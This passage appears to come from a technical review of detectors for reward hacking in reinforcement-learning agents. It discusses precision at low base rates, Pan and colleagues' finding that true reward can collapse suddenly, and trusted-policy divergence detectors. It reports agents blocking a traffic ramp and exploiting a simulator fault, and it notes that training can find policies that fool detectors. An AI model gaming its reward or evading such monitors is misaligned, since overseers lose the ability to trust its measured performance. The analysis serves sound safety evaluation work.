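The study's MuJoCo robots were HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant. Experts labelled 16.2% of the robots' episodes as exploitation, compared with 28.7% for the Atari games. Shihab and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the complexity of continuous control. They don't report precision or recall separately for the robots, so the 78.4% figure doesn't establish how accurate the detectors are on physical tasks.

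The labels also depend on the robots' intended objective. After three rounds of discussion and rating, a panel of five specialists chose energy efficiency as the true objective for the MuJoCo tasks. This is a sensible goal for a battery-powered robot, but the goal of the standard tasks is speed. A policy that runs very fast and uses a lot of energy could count as exploitation under the panel's objective and as a success under the task's own description. The paper gives no formula for efficiency. If efficiency meant only low energy use, a motionless robot would score best, whereas the cost of transport, which divides energy use by weight and distance travelled, would penalise standing still.

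### False alarms when exploitation is rare

Precision depends on how common exploitation is. If $\pi$ is the share of episodes with exploitation, $R$ is the recall and $F$ is the false-alarm rate (the share of honest episodes that the detector flags), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The figures from Shihab and colleagues, with exploitation in 21.3% of episodes, imply a false-alarm rate of about 6.1%. Suppose a well-designed task has exploitation in only 1% of episodes, and recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. Out of 10,000 episodes, the detectors would catch 82 of the 100 that involve exploitation and wrongly flag about 604 of the other 9,900. Precision would fall to 12%, so about seven of every eight alarms would be false.

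Shihab and colleagues report that a stricter threshold raises precision to 85–90% but lowers recall to 65–70%. The midpoints of these ranges imply a false-alarm rate of about 2.6%.

| Episodes with exploitation | Precision, normal threshold | Precision, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 21.3% | 78% | 88% |
| 5% | 41% | 58% |
| 1% | 12% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Researchers usually want to judge a policy, which they can run many times. Suppose they flag a policy only if the detectors flag at least five of its ten episodes. If errors in different episodes were independent, this rule would flag about one legitimate policy in 6,000 and more than 99% of exploiting policies. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a robot with an odd but valid gait produces unusual actions in every episode and may trigger the same false alarm each time.

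### Sudden drops in true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early study of detection, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) examined whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more often. They built nine proxy rewards for four simulators, including the traffic and diabetes simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues later used. They varied the size of the policy network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

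For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of these, the fall was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the traffic simulator, policies with small networks let cars merge, and only those with networks above a certain size blocked the ramp. Extrapolating the trend in true reward from the small networks would not have predicted this change.

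Most of the proxies looked reasonable by an ordinary statistical test, since proxy and true reward usually had a clear positive correlation over 30 runs of a policy, even where exploitation occurred. Greater capability was harmless for some proxies. In the Atari game Riverraid, agents earned reward for surviving without shooting, and larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the real game. However, some agents found a simulator fault that held the plane still at the start of a level, where it could survive indefinitely.

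These results limit what a benchmark's own baselines can show. FluidGym's standard PPO policy has two layers of 64 units, and the FluidGym paper tests widths of up to 256. Even if those policies turned out to use little wall power, the drag reward might still fail with a much larger network or a better algorithm. The paper cites a survey in which more than 75% of flow-control studies used PPO. In the paper's own single-agent tests, SAC consistently outperformed PPO. Published experience with drag rewards therefore comes mostly from one of the weaker optimisers.

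### Comparison with a trusted policy

True reward can fall without warning, so Pan and colleagues proposed a detector that doesn't need to measure true reward for each new policy. People first verify that one policy, usually with a small network, performs acceptably. The detector then runs an unknown policy and regularly compares its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would give in the same situation. The more they diverge, the more suspicious the unknown policy is.

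Pan and colleagues tested this detector on five tasks with 10 to 23 policies each. One of the researchers labelled policies as acceptable or problematic based on their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones. The table gives the chance that a problematic policy gets a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%. Both versions of the detector measure divergence with the Hellinger distance. One averages it over a run, and the other takes the difference between its highest and lowest values.

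| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | Average divergence (%) | Range of divergence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road measured | 9 of 16 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merging traffic, speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Epidemic response, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

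Neither version works well on every task, and a user wouldn't know in advance which to choose. A third version, which uses another measure of divergence, scored 45.2% on the epidemic task, worse than guessing. The numbers are also very uncertain. The first row has only 21 possible pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so 81.0% means 17 correct pairs. About half of the policies across the five tasks were problematic, far more than a designer would normally expect.

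A more basic weakness is that the method measures how much a policy differs from the trusted policy, not whether it is harmful. Opposition control would be a natural trusted policy for a turbulent channel. The refined controller of Cavallazzi and colleagues saves more power but responds to a different motion of the fluid, so the detector would probably flag it. A designer who rejected every flagged policy could never improve much on the trusted one.

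Pan and colleagues suggest using a detector's output as part of the reward to prevent exploitation, but point out that training will then search for policies that fool the detector. Shihab and colleagues likewise expect agents to adapt to detectors in practice.

### Does a detector need the true objective?

Exploitation arises because the reward leaves out something that matters. One objection to detectors that compare proxy reward with true reward is that they need a measure of what was left out, and anyone who has that measure could use it to score the policy directly. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a well-defined true objective. Their results also support the objection, since removing either of the detectors that use true reward reduces detection performance the most.

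The objection is decisive for wall controllers, because calculating wall power directly takes almost no computation. A detector that estimated wasteful actuation from the pattern of actions would be less accurate and would not save computation.

Detectors are more useful when true success is hard to measure, as when it requires trials on a real robot. A laboratory can run some of these trials, but not one after every training step. Suppose a team has 200 policies, of which ten exploit the simulator, and the detectors have the error rates estimated above. They would flag about eight of those ten and 12 of the other 190. Testing only these 20 on the robot would find most of the exploits with a tenth of the work of testing all 200. However, the detectors would have to work without the robot, and the two most useful ones in the study by Shihab and colleagues can't.

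Exploitation raises the simulated score, so a team that picks the highest-scoring unflagged policy may well pick one of the two exploits that the detectors miss. The policy chosen for use therefore needs the expensive robot test whether or not a detector has flagged it. If the team has only one candidate, it can skip the detector and test that policy directly on the robot.

A detector is more useful during training, when a policy changes thousands of times and its true performance may drop suddenly between two hardware tests. The team can use alarms to decide when to run the next test. It should also test a random sample of policies that triggered no alarm, because error rates measured on Atari games or traffic simulators may not hold for a new robot.
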